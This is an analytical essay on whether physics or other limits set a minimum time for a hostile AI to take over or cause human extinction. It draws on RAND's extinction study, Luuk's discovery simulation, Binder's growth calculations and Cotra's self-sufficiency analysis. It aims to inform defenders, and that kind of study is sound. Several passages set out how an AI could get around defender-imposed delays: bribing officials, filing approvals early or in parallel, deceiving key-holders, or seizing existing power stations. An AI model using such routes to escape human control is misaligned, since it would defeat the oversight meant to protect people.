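Trial and error can therefore supply a conditional bound. If a plan relies on a new technology that needs at least *n* successive tests of at least *t* each, the plan takes at least *n* × *t*. Physical limits, such as the energy a machine needs to copy itself, could help set a minimum time for this route. But even a proof that such nanomachines are impossible would rule out only Yudkowsky's example, and a defender still wouldn't know how long an AI would need by another route.

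### RAND's three routes to extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examines nuclear war, disease and climate change as routes by which AI might cause human extinction. The team chose these three because people commonly regard them as threats to human existence. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. For each route, they asked what an AI would have to do to kill every human being, but not whether it would want to.

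The team set a demanding standard, human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Nuclear war did not meet this standard, because people are so numerous and widely spread that some would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report at length, including its conclusion that there was "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction by this route.

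The other two results were less reassuring. The team thought that engineered diseases could come close to killing everyone, but that an AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not decide whether this was a likely extinction risk and would not rule it out. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the team called this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of its hypothesis, but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

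The team drew four requirements from the three cases. The AI would need to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer says an AI lacking any one of these would fail.

Vermeer examined whether an AI could cause extinction, not how soon, and gives no minimum time for any of the routes. Some of the findings still suggest that certain steps would be slow. The climate route would take a few hundred million tonnes of gas, which is less than the world's annual plastic production. If the figure were 300 million tonnes and a hidden industry could make 30 million a year, production would take ten years, giving inspectors a long time to notice it. But a larger industry would need less time, and an AI that chose another route would not need the gas at all.

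The fourth requirement seems more general. As people died, the power stations and data centres that the AI relied on would stop working, so it would first have to build replacements that could run without human workers. If that took years, it would delay any plan that required the AI to outlast its victims. Vermeer explains that the AI must outlast them because it would have follow-up work to do after society began to collapse, which is true of the three routes his team studied. In Yudkowsky's scenario, everyone dies at once and no follow-up work remains. Vermeer mentions that some people fear nanotechnology, but his team did not analyse it as a route. The fourth requirement may therefore apply to all three of RAND's routes but not to every possible plan.

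The list also leaves out combinations of routes, as the report acknowledges. The Sociable quotes its statement that a capable adversary might use several methods together, and that each could then be less deadly than it would have to be alone. Three routes can be combined in four ways, as three different pairs or all three at once, and showing that each route fails by itself does not show that the combinations fail. Likewise, showing that each route is slow by itself does not show that a combination would be slow. A rival who would need 240 days to build a factory, and who can find no complete factory for sale, might still buy an empty building and lease the machines within a month.

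### Barten's reply and the demand for an example

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). He complains that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three fields. He says the researchers who chose them were trying to predict what a mind much smarter than their own would do.

Barten also objects that RAND studied extinction when it should have studied takeover. People who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, which Barten calculates was only about 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. He argues that an AI could likewise show enough strength to end resistance, perhaps after manipulating what people believe or hiring helpers with stolen money. Once in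 control, it could cause extinction by any method and at any speed it chose.

The 0.01% is misleading because it leaves out the soldiers who died in the fighting and the invading army that made the threat of more bombing credible. An AI would need some equivalent of that army. But the example shows how much the time needed depends on the goal. The Dutch army surrendered five days after the invasion began, while killing 9 million people would have taken far longer. Defenders need to respond before they lose control, so even a proven minimum time to extinction would help them little if the AI could take control much earlier.

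A commenter on Barten's reply thought this was unfair to RAND, which had deliberately limited its study to extinction. The commenter also argued that a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools, and asked whether critics shouldn't start by naming a strategy that RAND had missed. Barten answered with examples of what an AI could do after taking control, such as ordering some people to kill others. These examples show why control matters, but they don't explain how the AI would get it.

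It is reasonable for the reader to demand that a critic name a fourth route if the critic claims to know that a fast one exists. But if the critic failed to name one, that would not show that every plan uses one of RAND's three. People had already proposed nanotechnology as a fourth.

The idea that an AI has a limited set of tools is more useful. If every plan had to go through one of a few known physical systems, the quickest of them would set a lower bound on the time needed, as the quickest way of getting a factory did. RAND's second requirement, control of key physical systems, partly meets this condition. But different routes use different systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants, and a new route might use one that nobody has listed.

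### A simulation of faster discovery

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, turned the argument about trial and error into a simulation to find out how much intelligence alone can speed up discovery (*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, 2026).

In his simulation, an agent chooses from a pool of hypotheses. Some would improve its abilities if confirmed, but many are useless. The agent tests one hypothesis at a time and keeps those that help. Some hypotheses become available only after it has confirmed others, just as nobody could test an aircraft engine before engines existed. In any one setting, an ordinary test takes the same time for every agent, whatever the result.

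The agents differ only in their skill at choosing what to test, a number *b* between 0 and 1. With probability *b*, an agent picks the best productive hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. If *r* is the share of hypotheses in the pool that are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. Luuk compares two agents, with skills *b*₁ and *b*₂, by dividing one chance by the other:

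*M* = [*b*₁ + (1 − *b*₁)*r*] / [*b*₂ + (1 − *b*₂)*r*].

*M* is how many times sooner the first agent can expect its next productive pick than the second. If *b*₁ = 0.9, *b*₂ = 0.1 and *r* = 0.1, the first agent succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 and the second with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so *M* is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. If every hypothesis is productive, *M* is 1, because even a random pick succeeds. As productive hypotheses become very rare, *M* rises towards *b*₁/*b*₂, which is 9 here. Luuk therefore argues that the advantage of intelligence is limited, however difficult the problem.

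He then ran the simulation 100 times in each of six settings. A test takes 1 time unit in most settings and 100 units in the two physical ones. The table shows the average time agents took to make all the discoveries available to them.

| Setting | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.9 | *b* = 1 (perfect selector) | Speed-up from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already known, no added duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
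| Most knowledge already known, 75% duds | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital, 90% duds | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, 90% duds, mandatory delays | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical, 90% duds | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, 90% duds, mandatory delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

The speed-ups run from 1.8 to 8.9 times. Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a sudden AI takeover. Intelligence helps little when there are no added duds, and when there are many it helps a great deal, but mostly because the less able agent wastes so much time. Going from no added duds to 75% increased that agent's time from 22 units to 98, and the abler agent's only from 12 to 13. If the tests are physical, even the perfect selector needs 902 units, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting.

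The last comparison is less informative than it looks. The perfect selector runs about nine tests in both settings (902 units at 100 units per test, and 9.4 units at 1 unit per test). It takes about 100 times as long in the physical setting because Luuk made each test 100 times as long. *Contra EY* and Yudkowsky disagree about how long real tests must take, and the simulation takes test length as an input.

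### What the simulated agents cannot do

The agents also all choose from the same pool of hypotheses. The smartest agent can find the best option at once, but it can never think of one the program did not supply. The model therefore assumes away the objection that a smarter planner has options nobody else has thought of. If the pool contained only ways of speeding up the rival's construction project, a perfect selector would immediately choose the best of them, but it could not choose to buy a factory instead.

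Luuk's lower bound holds inside the model. If an agent must confirm *n* hypotheses to finish, and each test takes a time *t*, no agent can finish in less than *n* × *t*. Such a bound needs a required step and a minimum time for that step, and the model has both only because the program fixes them. Outside the model, a more capable agent might find a kind of test that is ten times as fast. Its advantage in the worked example would then be about 48 times instead of 4.8, far above the supposed ceiling of 9.

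Luuk acknowledges that the fixed test time is the model's strongest assumption. He accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster, which the simulation leaves out. He answers that somebody must first develop and check the new instrument, which also takes time. That is a good reason to expect some delay, as in the early years of the Human Genome Project, but it doesn't show how long the delay would be.

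Two other choices make the simulated times longer than a hostile plan might need. The clock stops only when an agent has made every discovery open to it, but an attacker needs only the discoveries its plan uses. The agents also test one hypothesis at a time. An agent with several laboratories could test independent hypotheses at once, and its finishing time would then depend only on the longest chain of tests in which each depends on the last. If only three of the perfect selector's nine physical tests were in that chain, it could finish in 300 units rather than 902. Luuk correctly points out that running tests in parallel cannot remove the wait when each depends on the last, but this applies only to the tests in that chain.

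His evidence about real experiments comes from his own industry. Making a candidate drug takes days to weeks, toxicity tests take weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. Clinical trials show whether a drug is safe and helps patients. A planner with another goal might not need them, so the years they take are not evidence of a similar delay for technology in general.

Luuk applies the argument about experiments mainly to plans that need a new physical technology. He separates these from two other routes to a fast catastrophe. In one, a dangerous system already exists and the AI only has to get past whoever authorises the system's use. In the other, everything the AI needs is digital, so it can test ideas at computer speed. He also lists a series of conditions for a fast takeover: a superintelligence exists, it has or quickly gains the necessary knowledge, it quickly turns that knowledge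 into control, and it quickly misuses that control. He notes that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a takeover could still happen in another way if one of them fails.

### Delays that defenders impose

Slow experiments offer little protection on the first two routes, and Luuk relies on delays that people create on purpose. In the settings with mandatory delays, he represented the approvals and waiting periods of real institutions by picking ten hypotheses that many others depended on and making them 20 times slower to test in the digital setting and five times slower in the physical one.

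These delays slowed the ablest agents by the largest factor. In the digital setting, the time taken by the agent with *b* = 0.9 rose from 10.5 units to 51.5, which is 4.9 times as long. The time taken by the agent with *b* = 0.1 rose from 90 to 146, or 1.6 times as long. The abler agent wastes little time on duds, so waiting makes up most of its total. It still finished much sooner, and the delays added less time in absolute terms, 41 units against 56.

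The factory example shows why a defender might care about the proportion. Suppose a new law makes anyone who wants to build or buy a factory wait 60 days before starting. The 300-day construction plan then takes 360 days, 1.2 times as long, and the 45-day purchase takes 105 days, 2.3 times as long. A competitor who needs 100 days to respond, and who notices on the first day, could already respond in time to the construction plan and can now respond in time to the purchase as well.

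Defenders who impose a delay try to create a slow step that every plan shares, rather than find one in nature. Guards do this when they put several barriers around a nuclear vault. But a delay is a lower bound on time only if no plan avoids it. Even the simulated agents could finish without testing all ten slow hypotheses. Testing them all in the digital setting would take 200 units, but the agent with *b* = 0.9 finished in 51.5 on average. In the real world, the rival could lease a factory if the law covered only building and buying, or bribe an official to backdate the application.

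The rival could also apply long before it meant to act. A waiting period gives defenders time only if they notice the request when the wait begins and understand what it is for. Several waiting periods also don't necessarily add up. If an AI needs permission to use five systems, and each imposes a 30-day wait, it can apply for all five on the same day and have access to them after 30 days rather than 150. To make the waits add up, defenders would have to require each approval before the AI could apply for the next.

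Luuk argues that superintelligence does not imply, as some people hold, that every complex system has a flaw the AI will find. He agrees that if this were true, safety through control would be futile. To get around a delay quickly, an AI would have to locate a flaw, obtain the information and access to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do so depends on how people built the particular system. This is a fair answer to the claim that a bypass must exist, but defenders still have to show, for each system, that there isn't one.

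That is easier for some systems than for others. Luuk is least confident about purely digital ones, such as financial transfers at machine speed, where an AI might get past the controls and act at once. He recommends putting "physics in the loop", for example with physical keys and rules that require several people to approve an action. If a system cannot operate until two people in different places turn keys, no purely software attack can trigger it, even one that nobody has thought of. An AI could still deceive or bribe the two people, so the defender has to judge how quickly it could do so.

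Even a delay that nobody can bypass protects only the system it applies to. With a compulsory 48-hour wait before a missile launch, an AI would need at least 48 hours to launch those missiles, but the wait would not limit how fast it could take over without them.

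## Calculations of the fastest growth physics allows

An AI that wanted to do without people would need an industry that could run and expand itself. If its plan required that industry to reach a certain size, the plan would take at least as long as the growth. In a series of posts in 2026, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving with a physics PhD, made the fullest attempt to calculate how fast such growth could be. He summarized the early results in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder writes about economic growth and does not try to time a takeover, but he uses the method needed for the reply from physics. He looks for a process that every growing industry depends on and works out how fast it can go.

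### How fast an industry could copy itself

Today the number of available workers limits how many factories are worth building. If AI systems and robots did all the work, factories could produce the workers too. Growth would then depend on how quickly machines, buildings and power stations could produce more of themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the highest growth rate of an economy like this. Binder combined von Neumann's method with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium.

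Binder finds that output could double about once a year if machines replaced all workers and production methods stayed as they were in the United States in 2017. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. The result hardly changes if robots and computer chips cost ten times as much, because they are a small part of what the economy has to build. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months.

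If full automation is possible, Binder's figure is an upper bound on the time per doubling. Binder assumes no new technology, so a planner with better methods could go faster. The figure is easy to mistake for a lower bound on the time, because people who study growth bound the growth rate, and a lower bound on the rate is an upper bound on the time.

The present economy could not start at this pace, because it makes many consumer goods and few machine tools. Binder estimates that once AI could do all human work, electricity generation would take about four years to double and about two more to double again.

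*The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* considers only methods that people use now or have used before, and chooses those that suit an economy without human workers. Such an economy needs no offices or canteens, and it can build cheap machines that wear out quickly, because a machine that lasts 30 years does most of its work when the economy is already much larger. Some older methods also suit it better. A steel mill in 1947 used more labour and less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which is an advantage when robot labour costs almost nothing. Binder estimates that changes like these would give a doubling time of four to eight months, and he argues that existing or historical methods cannot do much better.

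A commenter on the post had already calculated a faster doubling time on paper, about five weeks for a machine shop that copies itself, though the calculation was cruder. The largest time saving came from making everything smaller. The commenter argued that most industrial processes run about five times as fast at a fifth of the size, and that although the products weigh 125 times less, the tiny factories can later build full-sized ones. Nobody has built such a shop, and some processes, such as heating things in ovens, do not speed up in this way. But the idea relies on familiar methods and Binder had not counted it, so existing methods may allow faster growth than his limit.

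Waiting times matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose that machines produce new machines worth *r* times their own value each year, and that each new machine takes *L* years to start work. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* × e^(*gL*) = *r*.

If *r* is 1 and there is no wait, the stock of machines doubles in 8.3 months. A six-month wait lengthens that to 11.8 months. If the machines were ten times as productive, the stock would double in 25 days with no wait, but it would still take about three months with the six-month wait. Much faster growth would therefore also require a shorter wait. Binder lists some waits that he thinks nobody can eliminate, including the time it takes for concrete to set and for a furnace's heat-resistant lining to cure.

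### Energy payback time

Binder then asks how fast growth could get with much better technology. He focuses on energy, because every physical process uses some. A power system's *energy payback time* is how long it must run to generate as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days.

Suppose that a power system puts all its output into building copies of itself, and that energy is the only limit on growth. If the system's energy payback time, the time it takes to produce the energy needed to build a copy, is *T* days, then each day's output can build at most 1/*T* of a new system. Capacity therefore cannot grow faster than 1/*T* per day. The new capacity also produces energy, so growth compounds, and after *t* days capacity is at most e^(*t*/*T*) times its starting value. Doubling therefore takes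 at least *T* × ln 2 days, or about 0.69 *T*. If some of the energy goes to other uses, growth is slower.

To make *T* as short as possible, Binder designed a minimal solar power system with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Ordinary panels last about 25 years, and most of their mass serves to make them durable. Binder's panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would staple to the ground and replace after a year. Batteries made from iron ore store energy for the night, and aluminium cables carry power to the industry.

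Building the system takes 900 kilojoules for each watt of average power it delivers 1,000 km away. The panels account for 154 kilojoules, the cables and other electrical equipment for 572, and the batteries for 174. One watt supplies 86.4 kilojoules a day, so the payback time is 900/86.4 = 10.4 days. Capacity therefore takes at least 0.693 × 10.4 = 7.2 days to double.

The 7.2 days leave out the energy needed to build the factories that make the panels and cables. A factory that runs for decades spreads this energy over a huge output, but in an economy that doubles every few weeks most factories are only weeks old. Binder estimates a breakeven time for each kind of plant, which is how long it must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that went into building it. An aluminium smelter breaks even after 16 days and a plant for silicon power devices after 151. When capacity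 grows at a rate *g* per day, the average age of a factory is 1/*g* days, so faster growth leaves less time to spread the cost. Adding up all 36 processes, Binder finds that the factories lengthen the payback time by 154*g* days. The fastest possible growth then satisfies

*g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1,

which gives *g* = 0.054 per day and a doubling time of 13 days.

Delays lengthen the doubling time further, because the builders must spend energy before the panels produce any. Furnaces must heat up slowly so their linings do not crack, and panels that robots finish at sunset produce nothing until morning. These delays raise the doubling time to about 16 days. Binder repeats the calculation for power used on the spot and for systems without batteries. Across the four designs, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if he allows 12 days of transport at every link in the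 supply chain.

In these calculations, a slow step can have little effect on the growth rate, whereas on a critical path it would delay the whole project. Refining copper by electrolysis, for example, takes about a week, longer than almost any other process in the chain. But it barely slows growth, because only a small share of the system's energy goes into the parts that depend on it.

### What the limit rests on

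Binder's results range from a year per doubling to a few days, depending on what he lets the planner use.

| What doubles | Assumptions | Time per doubling | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | Full automation, present methods | About a year | Government data on production |
| Whole economy | Full automation, best existing or past methods | 4 to 8 months | The same data, with estimated savings |
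| Energy supply | Minimal solar system | 10 days to a month | An engineering design |
| Energy supply | Nanotechnology that works locally | Several days not ruled out | Energy needed to make a thin panel |

Thermodynamics accounts for only a small part of these numbers. The second law sets a minimum energy for turning natural ingredients into a material, whatever the process. For aluminium in Binder's design, that minimum is 29 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 76 today. If every material in the 1,000 km system took only its minimum energy to make, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4. With free factories and no delays, the system could then double in 2.4 days. Without the long cables and the batteries, the same calculation gives a doubling time of about seven hours.

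Even the seven-hour figure depends on engineering judgements about how much of each material the design uses. The layers that absorb sunlight have to be a few hundred nanometres thick to do so, but they account for little of the energy used to make the panel. About half of that energy goes into plastic sheets that protect the panel from a year of weather. A designer who found a lighter way to protect it, or needed it for only two months, could use less material. Binder also had to estimate how heavy each factory would be and how long it would take to build, and Claude produced many of those estimates. With factories as heavy as today's, the doubling time would be about 32 days.

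Growth could be slower or faster than Binder calculates. The 16 days are a lower bound on the doubling time of this particular system, but nobody has shown that the system can be built or that no other system could grow faster. The battery needs a catalyst that lasts a year, and researchers have tested the catalyst for only hundreds of hours.

The design shows how a planner can avoid a slow process. A power converter today would use silicon carbide switches, but suitable crystals grow too slowly for an economy that doubles every few weeks. Binder uses ordinary silicon instead, although this makes the magnetic core about 2.7 times as heavy. An analyst who assumed that the converters needed silicon carbide could have calculated the crystals' growth time correctly and still overestimated the minimum time.

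Binder's calculation is also limited by what it leaves out. He excludes speculative technologies, such as machines that assemble objects atom by atom. He also rejects fusion as speculative, fission because plants take a long time to build, and fossil fuels because they are finite and would damage the climate. These are sensible choices for a forecast of sustained growth, but a hostile AI might not care about the climate. However, Binder estimates that fossil fuels and nuclear power would also have payback times of days to weeks at their physical limits.

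Binder returns to nanotechnology at the end. A nanotechnological industry that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would face the same physical limits on batteries and cables, so its energy supply would still take weeks to double. If it could do everything where the sunlight fell, it would need no batteries or cables, and the thickness of its solar panels would limit its growth. In that case, Binder cannot rule out a doubling time of several days.

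An economy cannot keep growing faster than its energy supply, but it may grow more slowly. According to the present-day tables, making all energy free would shorten the fastest possible doubling time only from about 7 months to 5.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips may set tighter limits than energy, but he finds those limits harder to calculate from first principles because the supply chains are so long.

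### Flies, rats and duckweed

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, reached a similar starting figure by simpler methods. American manufacturers own physical capital worth about twice what they produce in a year, which suggests that automated factories could double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. As a check, Forethought calculated how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of building another one. The initial estimate was about five months, which rose to roughly a year after allowing for new factories and cheaper planning.

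Growth would then speed up as robots became easier to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. On those figures, an industry that began with a doubling time of one year would take about two to ten years to reach a doubling time of less than a week.

Forethought bases its estimate of the maximum speed on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Bacteria double faster, but Forethought uses animals with brains because it is interested in machines that could do complicated work. It treats days or weeks as the shortest time in which a robot population could ever double.

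Flies and rats prove that some complicated things can double in days or weeks, but they cannot support a physical limit on growth because they don't rule out faster doubling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses fruit flies only as an indication of how fast industry might grow at its peak. It also explains that evolution may have missed faster designs because natural selection does not favor organisms that give up much of their own reproduction to build infrastructure that would let later organisms multiply faster.

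One reader of Forethought's note objected that a solar-powered factory has to collect enough energy to make the next factory's panels, which takes about a year with today's panels. Another replied that duckweed, a small floating plant, also lives on sunlight and can double in a day or two. Duckweed's growth shows that physics allows solar-powered things to double in days.

Binder accepts that living things can grow even faster, since some algae double every couple of hours. But he argues that algae cannot generate electricity, hold a large solid shape or carry energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power a real economy. This is a good argument against expecting a whole economy to double in hours, but it is less reassuring to a defender, because a hostile plan might use something that spreads like algae and needs no power grid.

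A plan might also combine the two. One of Forethought's readers suggested growing a large mass of small, fast-breeding creatures and then transforming it, much as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, into large animals that could build ordinary mines and factories. Nobody knows how to do this. The comparison with flies and rats assumes that the same machine must both grow fast and do complicated construction, and this plan would separate those tasks.

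Physicists can calculate minimum times for living things as well. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) considers two possible limits on how quickly something that copies itself can double: how fast chemical reactions can build its molecules, and how fast it can take in energy. The chemical limit varies very widely because a reaction's speed depends exponentially on the energy barrier its molecules must cross. At room temperature, lowering the barrier by 5.7 kilojoules per mole makes a reaction about ten times as fast. Catalysts lower these barriers, so the minimum time depends partly on how good a catalyst someone can design.

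### Bounding a function and bounding a goal

If Binder's limit is correct, no power system can double in less than 16 days on its own output. An AI that controlled one gigawatt of solar power would then need just over 14 doublings, or at least 226 days, to match the 18,000 gigawatts that the world uses now. A defender who needs 100 days to respond would have plenty of time if the growth was visible early on.

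This is a lower bound on the time needed to expand a power supply from one gigawatt to 18,000. It is a lower bound on the time needed to take over the world only if a takeover requires that expansion, as it would under some plans. Binder argues that military power still rests on industrial capacity, and that a country with a two-year head start would have four times its rival's production if output doubled every year. An AI that planned to win a war by outproducing everyone else would have to wait for its industry to grow.

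Other plans would need less. An AI that only wanted to keep its existing computers running might already have enough power and need no doublings. It could also seize power stations instead of building them, much as the rival in the factory example bought a factory. Binder's figure for the payback time of a solar panel, even if accurate, would not limit how quickly an AI could take over existing power stations.

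Energy payback time limits the growth of a solar power system that has to supply its own energy. An AI may be able to get energy from elsewhere, so payback time is not a firm limit on how soon it could build its first gigawatt of new solar power. At 900 kilojoules per watt, a gigawatt of Binder's system takes 900 trillion joules to make. Ten gigawatts of existing power stations produce that much in about 25 hours. Building factories and installing the panels would take longer.

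The industrial calculations are most relevant to plans to kill everyone. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain its power stations and computers, and eventually mine raw materials and make new chips. Like RAND's team, Cotra argues that an AI that wanted to survive would need to become self-sufficient before wiping out humanity.

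Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world, and keep firm control of it, while still depending on people for important physical work. In that case, the time needed to build a self-sufficient industry would be a lower bound on the time to extinction but not on the time to takeover. Even for extinction, the AI would not have to build everything from nothing. It could put robots into existing mines and power stations, or persuade people to build what it needed before it turned on them.

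### Two forecasts of AI without people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra discusses self-sufficient AI with Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology for *Understanding AI*. They use the same definition but make very different forecasts. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives less than a 10% chance that it will happen within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never will.

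Much of the disagreement is about robots. Lee thinks humanoid robots still lack good hands, break down too often and cost too much to repair. He gives the example of Starship, whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches. Six years before the conversation, the robots already worked well and Lee expected them to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but they still haven't. Even after somebody builds a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired ones into use.

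Cotra thinks poor control holds robots back more than poor bodies do, so better AI would make existing designs much more useful. Binder's estimate is also faster than Lee's. Binder expects that if AI could already do all human work, the number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years, because investors would turn existing industry over to making them. All three consider roughly the same route but disagree about how long its steps would take. They could settle some of this disagreement by tracking how many robots factories produce, how much the robots cost and how often they break.

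Cotra also allows for another route, in which a superintelligence directs people and robots in laboratory research and develops tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. She finds it hard to show that this route is very unlikely. Lee accepts that enough smart AIs would probably work something out, but he thinks it might take decades. Cotra and Lee list several signs of progress towards useful humanoid robots but none for this route, and it is hard to see what they could measure before somebody made the discovery. More robots or better robot hands would be weak evidence of how close the discovery was.

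The two routes do not explain the whole gap between ten years and 50, because Cotra bases her forecast mainly on automation with ordinary technology and large improvements in AI. But they affect what a defender can infer from each forecast. A shortage of good robots would be strong evidence of safety for some years if robots were the only route, but if there might be another, it would show only that the robot route was not yet available.

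The estimates also change if people help the AI. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society by giving instructions to people wearing cameras and earpieces, and that this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. He thinks such a society would need tens of millions of people, and he doubts they would put up with it. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to track that number, because if it fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to bribe or coerce enough people to let it replace the rest of humanity.

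In another issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median forecast of people who expect it within a few years. She separates the point at which machines could barely keep an industry going without people from the later point at which people would only slow the machines down. An AI would need to reach only the earlier point to survive alone, even if its production fell to a small fraction of what it had been. For a defender, the relevant definition is the weakest one under which a hostile plan could still succeed.

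### Limits and the assumptions behind them

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), by Georgetown University researcher Andrew Lohn, considers how hard limits would affect a very capable AI. No attacker can steal data faster than the network connection can carry it. Guessing a random password takes a certain number of attempts on average, however intelligent the attacker is. Lohn thinks an AI would be unlikely to break limits like these, and would more probably find an unanticipated way to make one of their assumptions false.

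Suppose a password has 12 random letters and digits, and an attacker can try a trillion guesses a second. Finding it would take about 50 years on average. That calculation is correct, but it applies only if the attacker has to guess. An attacker who tricks the owner into typing the password on a fake login page gets it in a few minutes.

An AI could get around the limits on industrial growth in the same way. It could take over existing power stations, use machines that need no long cables, or choose a goal that requires little industry, all without violating thermodynamics. Lohn adds that a proven limit is still useful, because it leaves defenders with the smaller job of protecting its assumptions. Just as someone who relies on a password's length has to guard against fake login pages, defenders who rely on the slow growth of an AI's own power supply have to guard existing power stations.

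Simpler limits have the same weakness. At the speed of light, a signal needs at least 42 milliseconds to pass straight through the Earth to the opposite side, and at least 67 milliseconds to follow the surface. This limits how soon a machine can react to an event on the other side of the world, but not how closely machines can coordinate, because they can set their clocks in advance and act at the same moment without exchanging a signal. The delay would hardly matter in Yudkowsky's scenario, where everyone dies within the same second.

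Freight takes much longer. The sea route from Shanghai to Rotterdam is about 19,500 km, so a ship travelling at 37 km/h needs 22 days. Ships could go faster, but the engine power needed rises roughly with the cube of speed, so halving the time would take about eight times the power. An aircraft covers the direct distance of about 9,000 km in ten hours. By Binder's energy figures, flying a kilogram that far takes about 59 megajoules, compared with 0.8 megajoules for the sea journey. That is more than it takes to make a kilogram of plastic, and not far below what it takes to make a kilogram of aluminium. A planner moving millions of tonnes would therefore have a strong reason to use ships.

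The 22 days therefore apply to a plan that needs large quantities of heavy goods from the other end of that route. A planner who needs one tonne of equipment can send it by air, and one who needs only a design can send it by cable and have the object made locally. If a competitor knew that its rival's machines weighed thousands of tonnes and that every usable one was in Shanghai, it could count on most of the 22 days to pass before they reached Rotterdam, provided they had not already left.

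## Whether failing to think of a faster plan is evidence that none exists

Physics limits how fast particular processes can go, but nobody has shown that every hostile plan must use a slow one. Analysts can still report that they looked hard for a faster plan and found none. RAND's team reasoned this way when it concluded that AI had no plausible way to cause extinction through nuclear war. A failed search may make a lower bound on time more probable without proving it, and defenders would like to know how much more probable.

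Philosophers of science have studied almost the same question, since scientists often trust a theory partly because nobody can think of another that fits the evidence.

### Theories nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* that this trust is often misplaced. In the early 19th century, Augustin Fresnel explained light as waves in an invisible material called the ether. His theory was very successful, but within a few decades physicists had a better one, in which light consists of electric and magnetic waves. The evidence available in Fresnel's time would have supported the later theory just as well, but nobody had thought of it. Stanford found the same pattern in many other cases and inferred that today's successful theories about things nobody can observe directly probably also have serious rivals that scientists have not yet imagined.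 Philosophers call this the *problem of unconceived alternatives*. Stanford attributes it to the limits of the human mind, and *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* quotes him as calling the mind "not well-suited to exhausting" the serious possibilities.

Some critics reply that individual scientists may miss an alternative that the scientific community as a whole would find. In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2011), Ruhmkorff found two answers to this criticism inadequate. He also argued that Stanford has no evidence of unconceived rivals to the theories scientists now accept. But in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019), he says that people who believe those theories still need evidence that no plausible rivals remain, which science may provide in the long run.

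Stanford's historical cases are all theories that somebody eventually thought of, because a theory nobody had thought of could not be listed. For plans, this kind of history is a reason to expect people to find faster ones than those on today's list, but it is much weaker evidence about plans that no human would ever think of.

### When a failed search is good evidence

In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén answers Stanford by working out when failing to find something is a good reason to think it isn't there. In his example, never having seen a pink elephant is some evidence that there are none, and much better evidence if somebody has searched for them diligently.

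Let *a* be the probability, before the search, that the thing does not exist. Let *s* be the probability that the search would find it if it did exist, which Dellsén calls the *sensitivity*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after a failed search that the thing does not exist is

1 / [1 + (1 − *s*)(1/*a* − 1)].

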